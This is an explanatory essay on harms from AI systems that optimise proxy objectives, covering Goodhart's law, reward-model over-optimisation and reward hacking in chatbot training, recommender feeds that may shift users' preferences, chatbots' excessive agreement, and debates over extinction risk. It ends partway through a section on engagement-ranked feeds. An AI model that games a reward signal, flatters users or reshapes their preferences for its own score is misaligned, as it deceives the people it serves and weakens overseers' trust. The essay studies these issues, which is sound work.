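# Present-day harms from AI systems that optimise proxy objectives

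## What a proxy objective is and how optimising one can do harm

Developers train or tune many everyday AI systems to raise or predict a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Social media platforms order posts by how likely each one is to draw a click or a reply, as a proxy for whether readers' time is well spent. Hospitals and insurers rank patients by a computed score that stands in for their state of health. Chatbot developers adjust their models towards answers that users rated highly, as a proxy for truthful and useful answers. Critics hold that such systems already do serious harm on a large scale. Others doubt the harm, or doubt that the proxy causes it, and the evidence varies considerably between kinds of system.

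The construct is what the decision-maker cares about, and the target is the recorded variable that the model predicts. If an employer wants to hire people who will do good work, and trains a model on the ratings that managers gave to past staff, good work is the construct and the ratings are the target. In health care, the construct may be illness and the target may be the cost of past treatment. Optimisation means any procedure that favours high scores, from training a neural network for weeks to sorting a list and keeping the top ten.

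### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Concern about optimising proxies is older than today's AI systems. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University illustrates this with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales rise and fall with population growth. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

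Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward published research. This differs somewhat from Goodhart's problem, in which a regularity collapses, because publications never measured teaching well in the first place. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell had noted the trouble with metrics before Goodhart did. Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it monitors.

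People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin recast Goodhart's remark in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then made it popular. Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the spread of audit through British universities, where national bodies had begun to scrutinise teaching, research and administration. Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern were all concerned with people and institutions, and none of them gave the idea a mathematical form.

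### Three routes from a proxy to harm

Harm arises most simply, without any pressure on the measure, when the target was a poor measure of the construct from the start, as at Kerr's university. A model that predicts such a target accurately reproduces its flaw. Suppose the employer's managers used to underrate part-time staff. A model that has learned their ratings will underrate part-time applicants, and a more accurate model will reproduce that bias more closely. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because it compares the model's predictions with the same ratings.

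A proxy can also track the goal well over the usual range but stop tracking it far beyond that range. For example, wind gauges may read too low above the speeds they were built for, so the usual relation between measured wind and storm damage no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, notes that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, and that the typical cases on which the designer checked the proxy give no sign of it.

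Lastly, people or their surroundings respond to the measure. Teachers teach to the test. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and some residents bred cobras to collect it. An engagement-ranked feed gives publishers a similar incentive to write whatever draws clicks. The response can also be unintentional. A recommender system changes what its users read and, over time, what they look for, which alters the data its developers will next train it on. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, discuss this feedback, which is called performativity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a simple version with one user whose preferences shift in response to recommendations, and found that optimising the measure could work against the goal. They conclude that testing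 such systems on a fixed dataset is not enough, because the dataset contains no users who react.

The standard taxonomy cuts the subject up slightly differently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it.
- Extremal: selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
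- Causal: the person in charge intervenes and thereby changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills on the strength of a wind map slows the wind that the map recorded.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the choice of measure.

Extremal failure happens when a proxy is pushed too far, and adversarial failure is one way people respond to a proxy. Causal failure includes cases of both kinds. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric without changing what pupils know, which directly breaks the link between grades and knowledge, whereas the windmills change the environment itself.

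A target that was poor from the start fits the taxonomy least well. The closest matches are the regressional variant and a subcase in which the designer ignored an additional cause of the metric, such as a manager's prejudice. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse caused by optimisation, and a measure that was always bad cannot collapse in this way. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online commentary, raises the related objection that regressional error does not look like what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it covers a great deal. This is a reasonable objection about the law's history, but it matters less to people who are scored, since a target that was wrong from the first day can do as much damage as one that went wrong later.

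### A worked example

Suppose a website wants to feature its most valuable article. Each article has a true value to readers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points. (The standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely values spread around their average.) The site cannot observe value, so it ranks articles by a proxy:

proxy = goal + error

Let the error also average 0 with an SD of 10, let it be independent of the goal, and let both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. An article that scores 30 on the proxy could owe its score to value, to luck or to a mixture. Since the two vary equally, the best guess splits the score evenly: 15 points of value and 15 of error. The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive in a slightly wider form, multiplies the proxy score by the goal's share of the total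 variance:

expected goal = proxy score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

With equal variances, that share is one half, so an item chosen for a high proxy score has on average half the advantage its score suggests. Choosing by the proxy still helps, and the winning article gets better as the site searches harder, but the shortfall also grows.

The results change if the error has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under the normal distribution. In the last column of the table below, the error still has an average of 0 and an SD of 10, but it is drawn from a power law, in which the chance of an error beyond some large size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size.

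| Articles to choose from | Winner's proxy score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | about 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 34 | about 0.3 |

With ten articles, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. With a million, the heavy-tailed winner has a proxy score of roughly 1,500 and almost no value, because one extreme error outweighs any contribution from real quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, ever stricter selection ends with an expected goal value no better than that of an item picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same sensitivity to give a rough warning about how selective a decision-maker can safely be when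 errors have thick tails. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most social scientists would think excellent, choosing anything narrower than the top 49% can be counter-productive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Even so, the value in the last column never drops below 0, the average of an unselected article. As long as the error is independent of the goal, choosing by the proxy cannot do worse on average than choosing blindly. For optimisation to leave people worse off than no optimisation, high proxy scores must tend to go with low values of the goal. Clickbait is an everyday example, if the headlines that promise the most tend to be on the articles with the least in them. Majka and El-Mhamdi model a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The goal starts at an average of 1 and cannot fall below 0, and its expected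 value sinks towards 0 as the required proxy score rises. For one setting of the model (an exponent of 3), doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this model, which reverses a result from the independent case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, where the goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

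Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome benign when the proxy becomes less informative but the goal keeps rising, weak when the goal stalls below its maximum, and strong when the goal falls to its minimum. Goodhart's law on its own therefore predicts very little about a particular system. The outcome depends on how large the errors are, how heavy their tails are and how they relate to the goal, which someone has to find out for each system.

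### Over-optimisation in language models

The best-known measurements come from training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. This score, the reward signal, is a proxy for what people would say if asked about every answer.

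Asking people to judge every answer costs too much, so Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model of the GPT-3 generation against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they did so. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

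The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-n the curve follows a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve in which the loss term grows with the logarithm of d. The team chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

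Independent normal error cannot produce such a curve, since in the worked example the goal kept rising as long as the proxy did. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where readers benefit. They think adversarial effects played no part, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. A larger limitation is that the gold model was not a person, so the experiment measured only the gap between two reward models. It left out the gap between a rater's label and the rater's real interest, which appears, for instance, when someone prefers an answer that only seems right.

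Later work has tested parts of this picture on newer models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked light-tailed, which makes the freak-error mechanism an unlikely explanation for those models, although they expect real errors to depend on the goal and warn that future reward sources may behave differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory gives a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows in proportion to

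√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence from the original model. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. They checked the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely (R² of about 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). The practical message is sobering. When data is the limit, a developer who wants to raise the ceiling by about 40% has to square the number of comparisons. Testing the law on human preferences remains to be done.

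Human raters are no longer the only source of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also covers AI judges and automatic checkers, such as tests that run a program to see whether it works. A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same score to a sound argument and a fabricated one that reach the same answer, even though checkers seem safer because they are objective. The survey attributes such failures to compressing many human concerns into a single score, which lets training exploit whatever the score leaves out. This explanation is a way of organising the findings and still needs to be tested itself.

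How much these results show is contested. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that the strong form of the law is plausibly the default, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The experiments lend some support to the first claim. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score, and a company whose real aim is truthfulness or wellbeing has no such score. The claim that the strong form is the default is weaker, because the outcome varies so much with the kind of error and the reward models in the tail study looked comparatively well behaved.

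### Harms that have other causes

Not every harm involving an AI system comes from optimising a proxy. In deliberate misuse, such as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the system does what its user intends, and the fault lies in the intention. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, the gap between what a system pursues and what it ought to pursue, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident. If people treat every bad result as proof of misalignment, the term becomes an explanation for everything. It also leaves open whose goals determine what a system ought to pursue.

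Ordinary prediction error is harder to separate from a proxy problem. A model may miss its target because it is too simple, because it learned from too few examples or because training stopped early. Maier and colleagues distinguish these errors from misspecification, in which the objective itself differs from what the developer intended. A thought experiment can usually tell them apart. If the harm would remain even if the model predicted its target perfectly, the target is at fault; otherwise, the cause is prediction error. To test this in practice, researchers can change only the target and see whether the harm changes. The distinction is less clear for reward models, because their errors begin as ordinary prediction errors and become a proxy problem when training starts to select for them.

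A crude rule can do harm without any learning or optimisation. A bank that refuses every applicant from certain postcodes is using address as a proxy for ability to repay, and the refusals may be unjust. They are evidence about bad proxies but little evidence about AI. Using a proxy becomes optimisation when someone searches for a better score, with or without machine learning. If the bank revises its list of postcodes every quarter and keeps whichever version recorded the fewest defaults, it is optimising, and its proxy can fail in the same ways as a trained model's.

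## Four views on whether AI misalignment is already a serious harm

People who say that misaligned AI already does serious harm are making several claims at once. Written out as an argument, they are:

1. Developers and operators optimise widely used AI systems for proxy objectives.
2. This optimisation, and not something else, harms people.
3. The gap between the proxy and what people want is misalignment.
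4. The total harm is large enough to count as serious today.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that companies and agencies optimise proxies. They disagree about the rest of the argument, and they hold more than two positions. Someone may believe that social media feeds make people miserable but not consider the feeds misaligned, because they make the money their owners wanted them to make. Someone else may accept the whole argument but think that a larger danger should take priority.

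### Misaligned systems already do serious harm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the whole argument, and his main example is social media. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* discusses algorithms that choose posts to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argued that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users' preferences until they are easier to predict than by just learning what each user likes, and that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. A reader quoted the passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users’ preferences?*, and asked what supported such a bold claim.

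Russell has since repeated the argument in an interview with the Foresight Institute, which getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI* summarises. He said that feeds learned to promote clickbait, and that even respected newspapers began to write teasers that hide the story. He added that a steady supply of slightly more extreme material moves people, over weeks and months, towards positions that make them predictable. He supports the general point with a mathematical result showing that a system that optimises hard for an incomplete objective pushes the variables the objective leaves out to extreme values.

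The clickbait effect is easier to believe than the change in preferences, because it requires only a system that favours whatever people clicked on before. To shift preferences for later gain, a system would have to give up some clicks now to get more later. Ranking posts by the chance of the next click does not reward that trade, though reinforcement learning over long periods could. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a Berkeley team that included Russell found that some recommender systems go from matching preferences to shaping them. The team used simulated users, so its work shows that the effect is possible, but how often it occurs on real platforms remains unknown. Russell's mathematical result also depends on the system being able to influence the ignored variables and gaining by changing them, which researchers would have to establish for each platform.

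In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, tried to estimate the size of the loss. They were writing for effective altruists, a movement that ranks problems by how much good extra effort would do. Their complaint was that Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter optimise clicks, time spent and daily users, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. The estimate runs as follows:

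2.4 billion hours of use a day ÷ 24 = 100 million people using the systems at any moment

100 million person-years of use a year × 1% lower wellbeing = 1 million QALYs lost a year

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health. The 1% is a guess that Vendrov and Nixon considered conservative. They said the true loss could easily be 100 times higher or lower, a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Because they compared current systems with hypothetical aligned ones, a user who loses 1% may still be better off than with no recommender at all.

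In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the essay's evidence of harm and found little. Two of its four links led to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that could equally have been used to argue against email. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak and speculative, and in October 2021 he and Nixon added a note to the essay saying so.

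After that concession, the essay gives little support to the claim that recommenders harm people. It still makes a case for improving them, partly because the work might help with aligning more advanced AI. Vendrov thought that some changes, such as optimising for users' considered judgements after the fact, would help even if recommenders did no particular damage. Shah doubted this too, because a system trained on considered judgements might strip out the mindless fun that many people want. Vendrov also said that a small but growing fraction of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out novel sequences of actions towards a goal, while Shah thought that most such systems repeated what had worked before. Russell's account of changing preferences is more plausible if Vendrov is right about this.

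In the same discussion, a Netflix engineer raised another difficulty, which was how to measure whether a recommender serves its users' interests. People say they want uplifting documentaries (their stated preference), but their behaviour suggests they want crime shows (their revealed preference). The engineer did not know what to conclude if serving the documentaries led more people to cancel. The engineer also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so its interests should roughly match what customers will pay for. This defence is weaker for free services that sell advertising, because their users never have to decide whether the service is worth paying for.

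The most direct test of Russell's view would be an experiment that changed only the objective. A platform would stop ranking for engagement, then measure any change in its users' opinions, mood and satisfaction many months later. A clear improvement would strengthen the case against the proxy, while no change would leave it weak. Outside researchers cannot run such a test at full scale without the platforms' help. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and Pedreschi, 2021) proposed a collaborative method for studying how recommender systems affect users.

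### The fault lies with owners and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree that AI can do serious harm but doubt that misalignment explains it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. By that definition, a feed that holds people's attention to sell advertising may be working as intended. They expect AI to cause large systemic harms, including entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions and the decline of the free press. They attribute these harms to people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, and see the technology as an amplifier.

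Narayanan and Kapoor's account of social media is mostly about markets and regulators. Companies arguably gave too little weight to safety, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor write that harm is extremely hard to attribute to social media, and that the research remains inconclusive and contested. To that extent, they share the doubts of those who think the harm is unproven.

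However, their narrow definition also covers systems that work as designed when the design fails to capture what the developer wanted. For example, if a hospital wanted to find its sickest patients but mistakenly ranked them by cost, its system would be misaligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor also severely criticise systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour. With Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, they read 387 news articles, competition descriptions and reports, found 47 real uses of such predictions and chose the eight most consequential. They reported the results in *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Seven criticisms of the systems' accuracy, fairness and efficiency applied to all eight. The team selected both the cases and the criticisms, so the result is evidence of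 shared weaknesses and does not measure how much harm each system did. They propose putting the burden of evidence on developers.

Their more recent writing still emphasises how people use AI. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, also in AI as Normal Technology, they accepted that chatbots' excessive agreement with users had harmed some people, in ways that surprised most observers. But they maintained that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys a system, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argued that restrictions aimed at anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those aimed at harms that have already occurred. To address misuse of AI, they prefer to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to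 harm.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna put the responsibility on owners more bluntly. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna directs research, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They listed harms including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Most of these could continue even if every system pursued a perfect objective, so better alignment would not resolve their complaint.

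In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) made the same case against a panel on extinction. Hanna objected that warnings about autonomous AI shift accountability away from the many people in government and business who decide what to connect these systems to.

Gebru's own recent criticism comes closer to Russell's, since she also thinks engineers have failed to specify what a system should do. In the AI Now Institute's February 2026 interview *Frugal AI*, she argued that the current approach to general-purpose models will never be safe because the models have no well-defined task. Her example was Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that doctors use to transcribe patient notes and that sometimes invents text. She recommends building small tools for specific purposes. Later in 2026, she told *Scientific American* that research incentives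 must be separated from corporations and the military.

Owners and optimisation can both be to blame. A company may choose to optimise engagement because it is profitable, and the optimisation may then raise engagement in ways that nobody at the company wanted. Specific cases could show which matters more. If a public body with no profit motive optimised the same proxy and caused the same harm, ownership would look less important than Gebru and Bender suppose. If internal records showed that managers knew of a harm and rejected a workable fix to protect revenue, the incentives would be the better explanation.

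### The measured effects are small or wrongly attributed

Some researchers doubt that the harm is large or that algorithms cause it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the behavioural research and finds that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average, and that a narrow fringe of people who look for such content accounts for most of it. It identifies three common misperceptions in public debate: that the average person sees a great deal of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation.

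David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation* that algorithms "reflect demand", and that demand appears to be the bigger issue. The philosopher Dan Williams gives another reason for thinking algorithms are wrongly blamed. He argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that America's difficulty in agreeing on basic facts has deeper causes than social media. If he is right, improving feeds would not remove most of that difficulty.

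They doubt that the ranking causes these harms because people with extreme views look for extreme material, and unhappy people may spend more time online. A link between heavy use and harm could therefore appear in the data even if the ranking had no effect.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of people. Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation (SD) and doesn't affect the others. The average effect is then 0.01 SD, far below the 0.2 SD that researchers conventionally call small. A trial would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yet on a platform with a billion users, the feed would be badly harming ten million people. Budak and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend holding platforms accountable for what happens at the extremes, where people consume the most false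 and inflammatory content. They also warn that there is little data from outside the United States and Western Europe, where the harms may be worse.

Trials can also miss harm that spreads through a whole society. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies often raise concerns while randomised trials tend to find small or no effects, and they argue that such trials may not settle the matter. A trial might change the feeds of a few thousand people for a month, while their friends, and the newspapers and politicians they follow, keep responding to the old ranking. If the harm comes through that wider response, it reaches both groups in the trial, and comparing them will not reveal it.

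If defenders of the claim of harm gave this reply to every disappointing trial, the claim would be untestable. Better experiments would change the ranking for whole communities or countries, and large effects would count heavily against the sceptics. Evidence that a feed gives people what they do not want is less decisive. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led team's finding that the "For You" feed on X treats outrage as interest. A sceptic can accept that finding and still doubt that the mismatch does much damage.

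The sceptics' evidence is almost entirely about social media, and it does not apply easily to risk scores, the numbers that agencies and hospitals use to decide how to treat a person. Harm from a risk score often follows from a recorded decision about a named individual, so investigators can trace it.

### Extinction risk should come first

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The preamble acknowledges "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explains that the statement is meant to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. The statement does not deny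 that AI does harm now. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft it and collect signatures, describe several present harms in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) and argue that they share root causes with extinction risk. Russell is also concerned about both present harms and future catastrophe. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell*, he warned of a catastrophe if people build advanced AI without knowing how to control it.

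The argument for priority usually begins with expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. About 8 billion people are alive today. By this measure, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is as bad as 80 million certain deaths, and cutting that chance to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, not counting people not yet born. Vendrov and Nixon made a similar comparison in their essay on recommenders. They used an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that put the scale of the problem of aligning human-level AI at 3 billion QALYs a year, 3,000 times their own figure for recommenders.

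The argument is stronger because extinction would be irreversible. When a risk score fails, by contrast, auditors can find the mistake, the agency can withdraw the score, and some victims can receive compensation. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, sets out this reasoning in a critical position paper. According to the reasoning, superintelligent systems that did not share human goals would pose a danger far greater than any other problem and would act too quickly and cleverly for anyone to stop them, so governments would have to act before such systems existed.

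Advocates add that the problem gets too little attention. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. It ranks the dangers of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares accepts that job loss and AI-assisted bioterrorism are real issues but treats them as secondary, because solving them would not stop companies from racing to build superintelligence. He says that measures against deepfakes are quite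 different from those needed to stop that race. He sees some overlap, but too little for governments to address the larger danger adequately by accident. He also thinks that there may not be enough time to start with familiar problems and work up to larger ones.

Critics dispute how urgent and how likely catastrophic misalignment is. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent, because a reckless or malicious person could use AI to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. Those who prioritise extinction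 risk can answer that a possible danger of this size justifies at least the research needed to measure it.

Expected loss alone also can't determine priorities, because they depend on how much difference an extra hour or dollar would make, and no one has a reliable estimate of that for extinction. If a present harm has a known, cheap remedy, working on it could be the better use of someone's time even if the larger danger is real.

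Findings about present harms can therefore do little to change Yudkowsky and Soares's view. A Lawfare review of their book identifies three questions on which their case depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The case for priority would weaken if the methods that control today's systems kept working on much more capable ones, and would strengthen if those methods repeatedly failed as systems improved.

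### Four questions to ask of each case

The argument that misaligned AI already does serious harm may succeed for one system and fail for another. Four questions help to test it against each case:

- How many people did the system harm?
- How badly did it harm them?
- Did the proxy cause the harm?
- What was the realistic alternative, including decisions by people?

The number of people harmed and the severity of the harm should be assessed separately, because a single total can mislead. If two billion people shared Vendrov and Nixon's million lost QALYs equally, each would lose a little over four hours of healthy life a year. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused people of fraud using risk profiles and, as Brauner and Chan recount, pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Adding up the losses might rank recommender systems as the greater harm, but many people would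 reply that no number of such small losses outweighs a ruined family. A platform may also have harmed far fewer people than the billion users exposed to its feed.

Researchers can test whether the proxy caused the harm by changing only the target. For a feed, the platform can randomly assign some users to another ranking. For a risk score, researchers can sometimes rebuild the model with a better target and see whose scores change. But a score is often only one step in the process that leads to harm. In the Dutch case, officials demanded the money back, and a better score would not by itself have made those demands less harsh.

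The realistic alternative to a recommender is easy to overlook. For a feed, it might be a list of posts from followed accounts, newest first, or a selection by human editors. The Netflix engineer was certain that people prefer the company's recommendations to random ones. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted. This commenter suggested a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. This is a much lower standard than Vendrov and Nixon's comparison with an ideal system, so a recommender could meet it and still fail theirs.

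The alternative to a risk score is usually a doctor, judge or caseworker, who also makes mistakes and may be prejudiced. If caseworkers wrongly flag 8% of honest claimants and a model wrongly flags 5%, the model does less harm on average. However, if every office uses the model, it may wrongly flag the same families each time they apply, whereas a family that meets one harsh caseworker may meet a fairer one the next time.

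## Do feeds ranked by engagement spread hostility and change opinions?

Most experiments on social media feeds compare engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time, with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. There is strong evidence that engagement-based ranking changes what people see, but the evidence that it changes their opinions is weaker and varies between platforms.

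### How an engagement-ranked feed works

When a user opens the app, the platform's software goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, from strangers.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking, replying or sharing.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results.
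4. It sorts the posts by total score and shows the highest first.
5. It records what the user does, and the company trains later versions of the model on those records.

The third step amounts to a simple sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Such a system relies on users' revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they do.

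Changing the weights given to likes and replies can reorder a feed even if the predicted chance of each stays the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a political post, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a reply counts twice as much as a like, the photo scores 0.12 and the political post 0.10. If a reply counts ten times as much, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post 0.34, so the political post moves above the photo.

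### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed ranking to give far more weight to shares and reactions, while discounting those from people outside the user's circle of friends. It called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", using counts of shares and reactions as a proxy for meaningful contact between people.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, modelled what happens when a platform gives more weight to likes and shares. In the model, a click adds 1 to a news item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount that the platform sets. Popular items rank higher, and people click more on higher-ranked items, so early reactions have lasting effects. People with extreme views are also more likely to like or share. If the platform raises the weight on likes and shares, engagement increases, but extreme items move up the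 ranking and accurate ones move down.

This result depends on who reacts. Most people in the model have roughly accurate information. If everyone were equally likely to like or share, as may be true of non-political news, their reactions would move accurate items up the feed, and the same change would make people better informed.

Germano and his co-authors then looked for the effect in Italian opinion surveys from June 2017 to June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after Facebook's change. Relative to the others, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, where 36% of respondents had placed themselves before. Affective polarisation, which is sympathy for one's own party combined with hostility towards others, rose by about 0.12 SD. (The paper's text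 puts the rise at around 0.9 SD, but the figures in its own table imply 0.12.)

The Italian surveys had no question about Facebook use, so the team used general internet use as a proxy. Italy also held an election in March 2018, and the campaign may have affected people who follow politics online differently from other people. The estimates did not shrink when the team left out January to March, which makes the campaign a less likely explanation, although its effects could have continued after the election. US surveys with questions about particular platforms gave results in the same direction.

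### How engagement can rise while users lose out

People can spend longer on a feed without liking it, although a company might argue otherwise. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, comparing the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been the right decision if it had held salad.

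In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's judgement counts as welfare. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered self, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one post takes.
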